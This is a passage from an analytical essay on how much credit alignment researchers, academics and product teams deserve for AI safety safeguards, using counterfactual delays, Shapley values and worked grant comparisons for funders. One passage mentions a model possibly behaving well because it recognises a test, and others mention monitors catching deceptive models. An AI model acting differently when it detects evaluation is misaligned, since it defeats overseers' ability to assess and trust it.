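The alignment community has the longest middle delay in every row, but the ranges overlap for every safeguard except hidden-misalignment tests. For classifiers, its lead over product teams is 0.2 years, which is far too small to mean anything.

Two other safeguards would probably fall between these extremes. Dangerous-capability testing also began largely with alignment researchers, including the group now called METR, which tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. But governments worried about weapons would have had their own reasons to demand it. AI feedback, which Anthropic described in 2022, would probably have come soon anyway because it saves companies the cost of human raters.

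The ranking depends most on how good a substitute has to be. If an ordinary moderation filter counts as equal to a constitutional classifier, and supervised fine-tuning counts as equal to RLHF, removing either research community would cause almost no delay in the first two rows, because companies already had both substitutes. Product teams would then rank first for these two safeguards, the ones most users encounter, with delays of 1.4 years for classifiers and 0.4 years for training. Accepting cruder substitutes doesn't change the ranking for hidden-misalignment tests, because an ordinary quality check can't find a fault that the model conceals.

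For monitors, the ranking depends on how we classify people. Suppose we move alignment-minded researchers at universities into the academic group. If the yearly rate without alignment researchers then rises from 25% to 40%, and the rate without academics falls from 70% to 35%, the delay becomes 1.4 years without alignment researchers and 1.6 years without academics, so academics now rank first.

The ranking also depends on which safeguards are compared. Two of the four are specialities of the alignment community. Product teams would almost certainly come first in a table of parental controls, age-appropriate answers and spam filters.

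### Why single removals do not add up

Each delay in the table is for losing one community while the other two remain, so adding the figures across a row doesn't give the delay from losing several at once. For classifiers, the two research communities' delays add up to 2.4 years. But if both lost their motive, hardly anyone would be studying attacks on models or expecting catastrophic misuse. A yearly rate of 10% would then be plausible, which would make the delay 6.6 years.

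As a simpler example, suppose a safeguard provides 12 units of protection and needs product teams plus either the alignment community or academic researchers. Removing either research community alone leaves the protection intact because the other can do the research, but removing both eliminates all 12 units. Someone who looked only at the single removals might conclude that the world could do without both communities.

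Joint necessity has the opposite effect. If the safeguard needs all three groups, removing any one of them loses 12 units. The three losses add up to 36, although there were only 12 units to lose. Each figure is correct for its own removal, but it would be a mistake to add them up or to let each group claim sole credit for the 12 units.

Real safeguards can be both substitutes and complements. Automated tests and monitors of a model's internal activity are partly substitutes because either may catch a deceptive model. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, as Opus 4.6 might have done, testers need a monitor to interpret the result.

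Christiano offered a rough check on such claims in the exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He objected that if Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT were right, the effects of separate causes would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. Investment in AI also depended on whether OpenAI existed, what Google's leaders decided and how well the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, worked. If the effect of each of these were estimated as generously as ChatGPT's, the sum would be many times the total variation.

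Another participant replied that effects can legitimately add up to more than the total, as when neither of two founders would have started a company without the other.

A later comment corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a typical deviation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The sizes of the hundred effects then add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical variation, without contradiction.

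The check still catches extreme claims. If the groups don't hinder each other's work, removing one can't reduce a safeguard's value by more than removing all of them would. Three groups can therefore be credited with at most 36 units in total for a safeguard worth 12, and anyone who claims the full 36 should be able to explain why each group was indispensable.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

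The Shapley value divides the total so that the shares do add up. It is a share of joint credit, found by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. For the safeguard that needs product teams plus either research community, there are six possible orders:

| First to join | Second | Third | Who completes the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product teams | Alignment | Academics | Alignment |
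| Product teams | Academics | Alignment | Academics |
| Alignment | Product teams | Academics | Product teams |
| Alignment | Academics | Product teams | Product teams |
| Academics | Product teams | Alignment | Product teams |
| Academics | Alignment | Product teams | Product teams |

In each order, the group that completes the safeguard adds all 12 units. Product teams complete it in four of the six orders, so their Shapley value is 4 × 12 / 6 = 8. Each of the two research communities completes it in one order, so each has a value of 12 / 6 = 2. The three values add up to 12.

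If all three groups are necessary, the last group to join completes the safeguard. Each group is last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2 × 12 / 6 = 4.

Nuño Sempere argues in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value measures impact better than removing one party at a time. The parties' shares always add up to the total impact, and parties that contribute equally get equal shares. It doesn't matter who joined first, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. Sempere points out that only one formula meets all these conditions.

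One of Sempere's examples is the invention of calculus. Leibniz would have invented it without Newton, and Newton without Leibniz, so removing either one would not have prevented it. Shapley values give each of them half the credit. The same reasoning applies to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous model, and one copy is enough to do all the damage, removing any one of them would not reduce the damage. Shapley values assign each person a tenth of it.

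Sempere also argues that chasing individual impact can lead people to choose worse projects. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and produces 15 units of good, while two separate projects need one donation each and produce 10 units apiece. The joint project would fail if either donor withdrew, so each can claim all 15 units. If they choose by what they can claim, both will prefer it to a separate project worth 10, even though the two separate projects produce 20 units in total. Shapley values avoid this mistake because each donor gets credit for 7.5 units in the joint project and 10 in a separate one.

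The shares depend on how we group people. In the example where all three groups are necessary, suppose we divide the alignment community into non-profits and company researchers, both necessary. Each of the four parties then gets 3 units, so the alignment community's total rises from 4 to 6 even though the history is the same. Sempere gives a similar example in which a charity sends reminders about vaccinations that a government provides. The charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one party, but $2.20 if it counts as ten necessary agencies.

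Shapley values also require more counterfactuals than removing one community at a time does. Three communities have eight possible combinations, including none and all of them, while 20 research groups have more than a million. Someone making the estimate would have to judge how soon each combination would have produced the safeguard, and even the estimates for removing one community have wide ranges.

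### A fair share is not the effect of acting

The main objection to using Shapley values for decisions is that they don't show what a choice will change. In the first 12-unit case, the alignment community's share is 2, but adding that community never produces 2 units. It produces 0 if the academics and product teams will do their part anyway, and 12 if the academics have left the field.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argues that we should measure a person's contribution to a joint result by the difference they make compared with the alternatives, not by their share of the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates the argument with two people who together save two lives. Neither could have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did. On this view, each should count their action as saving two lives, because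 both lives would have been lost without it.

But Parfit also thought that an act that makes no difference alone may be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this reasoning, each of the ten people with the dangerous model may have acted wrongly, and we don't need to divide the damage between them to say so.

If Bob has already paid for the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by funding a separate project, so joining is better. If she still compares the Shapley shares of 7.5 and 10, she will choose the separate project and produce 5 fewer units. Defenders of Shapley values reply that Bob's decision has been made and should be treated as fixed. Alice is then the only party, so her Shapley value equals the effect of her action.

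Both measures can go wrong if several parties are still deciding. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* describes three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team succeeds while the other two fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Across the three teams, these chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If every team counts only its own 12.5%, all three might give up on a clearly worthwhile project.

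A critic replied that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might drop out, each team's chance of making the difference is higher, so the teams should estimate what the others will do or ask them.

The discussion also produced a case in which Shapley values mislead. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. These are the expected results:

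| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With three teams, the net gain is 1 and each team's Shapley value is a third of that. This is above zero, so a team that compares its share with doing nothing will join. All three then try, although one or two teams would have produced a net gain of 2. The third team adds 1 unit of expected value at a cost of 2, which it would see if it looked at the effect of its own decision. After discussion, the essay's writer agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for this problem, but still thought that people who count only their own effect tend to cooperate too little.

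## Using the estimates to decide where money goes

All the alignment community's past work on tests for hidden misalignment may have brought those tests forward by an estimated 3.5 years. That work is already done, so a funder with $10 million to give away in December 2026 can only add to what exists.

The next grant may achieve much less than the average one did. Suppose a community spent $200 million on a safeguard and brought it forward by three years, an average of $67 million for each year gained. If the first $50 million accounted for two of those years, the remaining $150 million accounted for only one, and another $10 million might add almost nothing. The next grant can also achieve more than the average one did, for instance if researchers have just gained access to a model good enough for experiments they couldn't run before.

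Some analysts use the average anyway, because the effect of one more researcher is hard to judge. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) estimates the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. For AI safety research, Sempere divides the community's total cost by its total effect. The inputs are 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, careers of three to seven years so far, and a total risk reduction of 0.01 to 2 percentage points. For example, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1 billion. If they reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, or 50 basis points, each basis point cost $20 million. Sempere's estimate ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

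Sempere applies this average to new researchers, arguing that entrants to MATS, a selective training programme, are probably at least as good as the community as a whole. That is plausible for the programme's best entrants, but if the next recruits achieve half as much as the average researcher, the $20 million figure doubles to $40 million. Sempere also warns that the figure would have to change if another billionaire paid for all the plausible technical research.

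To get from a community's past effect to the value of a grant, a funder therefore has to ask:

- How many groups are working on the problem now?
- How likely is this team to succeed?
- What will other funders and companies do if the team doesn't get the money?
- For how long will anyone need the result?

### Two grants of $10 million

As an illustration, suppose grant A would fund a team with a 30% chance of producing a safeguard in a busy area, where the rediscovery rate is 60% a year. Grant B would fund a team with a 15% chance in a quiet area, where the rate is 10% a year. Users would need each safeguard for three years. Areas that companies neglect are the most likely to have a rate as low as the one in grant B's area.

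The expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the expected years lost without the safeguard. The unit is the safeguard-year, which is one year in which a safeguard is in use that would otherwise have been missing:

grant A: 0.30 × 1.56 = 0.47 safeguard-years

grant B: 0.15 × 2.71 = 0.41 safeguard-years

Grant A costs about $21 million per safeguard-year and grant B about $25 million. Grant A is slightly better value, even though its work is more replaceable, because it is twice as likely to succeed. Whether either is a good price depends on what else the money could buy. Sempere illustrates this with a pair of headphones worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who had no reason to pay that much when excellent ones cost under $500.

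Grant A's lead is fragile. If the rediscovery rate in its area is 90%, the expected loss without the safeguard is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 years, and grant A's gain falls to 0.33, below grant B's. The two grants tie at a rate of about 72%. Grant A's lead also assumes that rivals finish only at the end of a year. If they are equally likely to finish at any time, grant B leads, with a gain of 0.39 to grant A's 0.33.

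The calculation also assumes that the funded team delivers at once. If it needs a year, a rival has a 60% chance of delivering first in grant A's area and a 10% chance in grant B's. If the three years of need start after that year, the gains fall to 0.19 for grant A and 0.37 for grant B. Grant A is therefore the better choice only if its team can deliver quickly.

The time left matters even more:

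| Years of need | Gain from grant A | Gain from grant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A funder who expects a short deadline should give more weight to success and less to replaceability, since rivals have little time to catch up in either area. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder of AI safety, has a team that plans for AI transforming society within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across longer timelines (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

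Crowding is changing quickly too. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest with rough figures for eleven funders, implies a total of about $550 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. If that growth raised the number of groups in grant B's area from two to six, each with a 5% chance of success a year, the rediscovery rate would rise from 10% to 26% and grant B's gain would fall from 0.41 to 0.34. An estimate based on the field in 2020 could therefore make a grant today look more valuable than it is.

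### What analysts have concluded

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech concluded that a large academic contribution probably doesn't make AI safety a lower priority for donors. Even counting academics, the field was tiny compared with investment in making AI more capable, and small for its importance. One commenter added that almost any cause looks less neglected if we count everyone in a related field. Universities employ many people who study animals, for example, but that doesn't mean animal welfare gets enough attention.

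This helps a donor choose between AI safety and other causes, but not between grants within AI safety. Leech thought the model might also affect the choice between grants, but that the model alone couldn't settle it. Another commenter suggested separating past contributions from expected future ones. The commenter argued that a field branches out as it grows, so general research contributes less and less to any problem outside the field's main interests. On that view, academics may have helped alignment a great deal in the past and still be a poor choice for the next grant. The commenter allowed for an exception if alignment became one of the field's main interests, and the growth in safety papers suggests this may be happening.

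Leech also worried that people would announce victory too early and discourage investment. Merton warned that cutting duplicate work can make a discovery less certain. If 18 equally capable groups produce the 60% rate in grant A's area, and half of them close because funders think the area is crowded, the rate falls to 37% and the gain from a grant like A rises from 0.47 to 0.61.

The analysts who classified eight years of conference papers advise improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work instead of only adding more researchers, because most of the growth in safety papers now comes from outside the established safety organisations. Rapid growth is a reason to expect less from each extra researcher, but paper counts can't show whether money would make the existing research better. More researchers may still be valuable in areas with hardly any papers, such as control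 and model organisms.

Coefficient Giving is less worried about the number of people in the field. It says the field needs many more, and reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The two positions are compatible if the shortage is of people who can lead projects, while the growth is mostly in people who can write papers. Coefficient Giving is also following some of the analysts' recommendations by encouraging its existing grantees to spend more on computing power and on salaries that attract top talent.

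### What funders ask applicants

Major funders publish the criteria for their open calls, which show how much weight they formally give to what would happen without a grant. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical research across 21 areas. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a call on trustworthy AI in 2026, with grants of up to $5 million or more.

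| Call | What the funder assesses | Closest it comes to the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, governance | theory of change, track record, judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness, scale | prefers to leave projects under $200,000 a year to other funders |
| Open Philanthropy, technical | fit with 21 research areas | in one area, excludes faults that developers will probably fix |
| AISI | relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, team | applicants explain why they need financial assistance |
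| Schmidt Sciences | fit, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team, cost-effectiveness | none; applicants explain what follows from success or failure |

None of the four includes a general criterion about what would happen without the grant. Their criteria mostly cover the chance of success and the value of succeeding, which are only part of the calculation. A funder who used these criteria alone and valued both safeguards equally would score grant A twice as high as grant B, whatever the rediscovery rate.

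The technical call contains the best partial test. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its research areas, invites work on inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal. It excludes cases where the model merely makes a mistake, because Open Philanthropy expects developers to fix those as they make models more capable. In effect, Open Philanthropy judges that product teams would do that work anyway. It also acknowledges that its list of areas leans towards those its evaluators know and isn't an objective ranking. A little-noticed area with a low rediscovery rate could therefore be missing simply because no evaluator has worked in it.

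AISI's question about need is weaker, because a team can truthfully say that it needs the money even if three other teams are about to finish the same project. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants justify their need for assistance in a short note on the budget and must declare any funding from elsewhere.

Funders consider more than their written criteria. Coefficient Giving aims its grants at important, neglected problems and tries to create organisations it thinks should exist but don't. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, asks for donations on the grounds that it fills roles no other organisation does. It also publishes anonymised grants it narrowly rejected. These give donors some idea of what an extra dollar would fund, which a community's average effect doesn't show.

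A full counterfactual estimate for every grant would be impractical. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it has been shortening its investigations. Twelve days after the first conversation with the founder, it approved $10 million for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But asking an applicant who else is working on the problem would take little extra time.

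### When funders displace one another

The effect of funding a grant also depends on what other funders would have done. If another funder would have paid for grant A, the first funder's grant frees $10 million of the other funder's money, and its effect is whatever that money achieves elsewhere. If the other funder spends it on a project worth 0.30 safeguard-years, the first funder has contributed 0.30 safeguard-years, not the 0.47 estimated for grant A.

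GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes a case from that year in which a donor told the charity evaluator in confidence about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of at most $6.3 million, while the donor favoured a maximum of $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had fully accounted for the donor's planned $1 million gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from everyone else. SCI would still have received $6.3 million, so the gift would have added nothing to its income. If the donor had instead said nothing and given at the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. Donors would therefore learn to hide their plans. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes, so the gift raised SCI's expected income by $500,000.

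Splitting the difference is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of each side's contribution. One commenter proposed weighting the two outcomes by the $3.3 million that GiveWell would otherwise direct to SCI and the donor's $1 million. That gives a target of $6.53 million, so the gift would add only $230,000. Shapley values would split the benefit of cooperating equally, but each side would first have to say what it would otherwise have done with the money.

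GiveWell also tried to prevent the problem. Good Ventures, the foundation that now supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, announced its grants before the giving season instead of topping up each charity at the end. Had it topped them up, a small donor who chose one charity would just have caused Good Ventures to give more to the others.

A fixed commitment of this kind protects small donors only for a while. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) examines a policy under which a large donor pays a set share of a charity's funding gap each year. Suppose the gap is $10 million and the large donor pays half of whatever remains each year. With no other donors, it eventually pays almost the full $10 million. If a small donor gives $1 million in the first year, the large donor eventually pays about $9 million instead. The charity gets the extra money sooner but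 no more in total. A small donor's gift displaces less of the large donor's money when the need doesn't carry over to the next year, such as testing a model before its release.

Joint funding creates the opposite problem, in which several funders claim the same result. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 supporters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. If each claimed all 60 projects in the first round, the claims would add up to 960 projects. AISI reports that OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million. Without that money, the round would have funded about 12 fewer projects of average size, assuming nobody else filled the gap. That probably overstates OpenAI's effect, because the reviewers would have dropped the weakest proposals first.

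Copying other funders doesn't solve either problem. Sempere describes two funders with the same first choice of project but different second choices. Each has a reason to wait for the other to fund the first choice, which may delay the project. Funders who defer to one another can also all turn down a good project because each assumes that the others know something bad about it. This risk may grow as more donors use the same adviser. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

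### Should past credit influence grants?

Some researchers think funders should judge a project by its technical content, not by the community it comes from, because the content determines whether the project will work. Some studies by people who never think about catastrophic risk do more to prevent it than studies by people who do. AISI's fund largely follows this principle. Independent researchers and teams from any university, start-up or non-profit can apply, and reviewers assess the proposal and the team's ability to deliver it.

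Technical content is the right basis for estimating a proposal's chance of success, but a funder can't tell from it who else would do the work. Suppose two teams submit equally good proposals for the same probe for detecting deception. One belongs to a company that will build the probe for its next model anyway, while the other will study something else if it doesn't get the grant. Only the second team's work would change with a grant. A team's research community is rough evidence of what the team would do without funding, and a funder should stop using it once there is better evidence about the team itself.

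The objection has less force when a funder supports a whole organisation. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Nobody can review the technical content of experiments that these organisations haven't planned yet, so the funder has to rely on the organisations' people, motives and record.

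Paying for past credit can also mean overpaying, even if no group exaggerates its contribution. In the 12-unit example where all three groups were necessary, a funder who paid each group $1 million per unit would spend $36 million on $12 million of benefit. Such payments also give groups reasons to inflate their claims, play down their rivals, or keep a dataset private so that they remain indispensable.

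Funders can reduce this incentive by paying for future work and treating past credit only as evidence of skill. They can also reward the people who choose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for donors, gives about 20 volunteers a combined $10 million to distribute, according to its *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. Their budgets later change through what the fund calls "impact futures". Grantees gain less from boasting under this system, but someone still has to judge how good the grants were, and that person may be open to persuasion.

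An easier protection is to ask for facts that a funder can check: which other funders have received the proposal, who the nearest rival is, and what the team will do if the proposal is rejected. Applicants will be tempted to say that the work would stop without the grant, but a funder can test that claim later by following up with the teams it turned down.

These estimates can inform budgets despite their uncertainty, because the usual criteria are uncertain too. The estimated delay for monitors of a model's internal activity, for example, ranged from 1.0 to 6.6 years without the alignment community. But in the two-grant example, lowering grant A's chance of success from 30% to 26% produces a tie, and few reviewers could tell those chances apart. Leaving out the rediscovery rate doesn't avoid the uncertainty, because doing so assumes the rate is the same for every grant.

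A better estimate has limited value, however. Suppose a funder thinks the rediscovery rate in grant A's area is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Grant A would gain 0.66 safeguard-years at the lower rate and 0.33 at the higher one. The average of 0.50 is more than grant B's 0.41, so the funder should choose grant A. A funder who knew the true rate would choose grant A at 30% and grant B at 90%, for an average of 0.53. Knowing the rate improves the expected result by about 7%, which is worth roughly $700,000 on a $10 million grant if gains rise in proportion to spending. That would justify a few weeks of an analyst's time, but not a large research programme for each grant.

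To handle uncertainty, Sempere suggests that a funder enthusiastically back a project that reduces extinction risk for less than about $5.4 million per basis point, and reject one that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point. The lower threshold is all the money available for reducing such risks divided by the total risk. The upper one is based on the largest effort that humanity could plausibly organise. The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 500, so a funder can use them to rule out very poor projects but rarely to choose between two good ones.

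A rough rediscovery rate can be enough to choose between two grants that are otherwise close. If every plausible rate for grant A's area lies between 75% and 95%, and grant B is the better choice at any rate in that range, the funder doesn't need a more precise figure. If the range is 40% to 90%, the better choice depends on the true rate, and the funder could reasonably split the money or give more weight to other considerations. Moving a lot of money between whole communities requires stronger evidence, because most of the estimated delays overlap and a large enough move would itself change the rediscovery rates.
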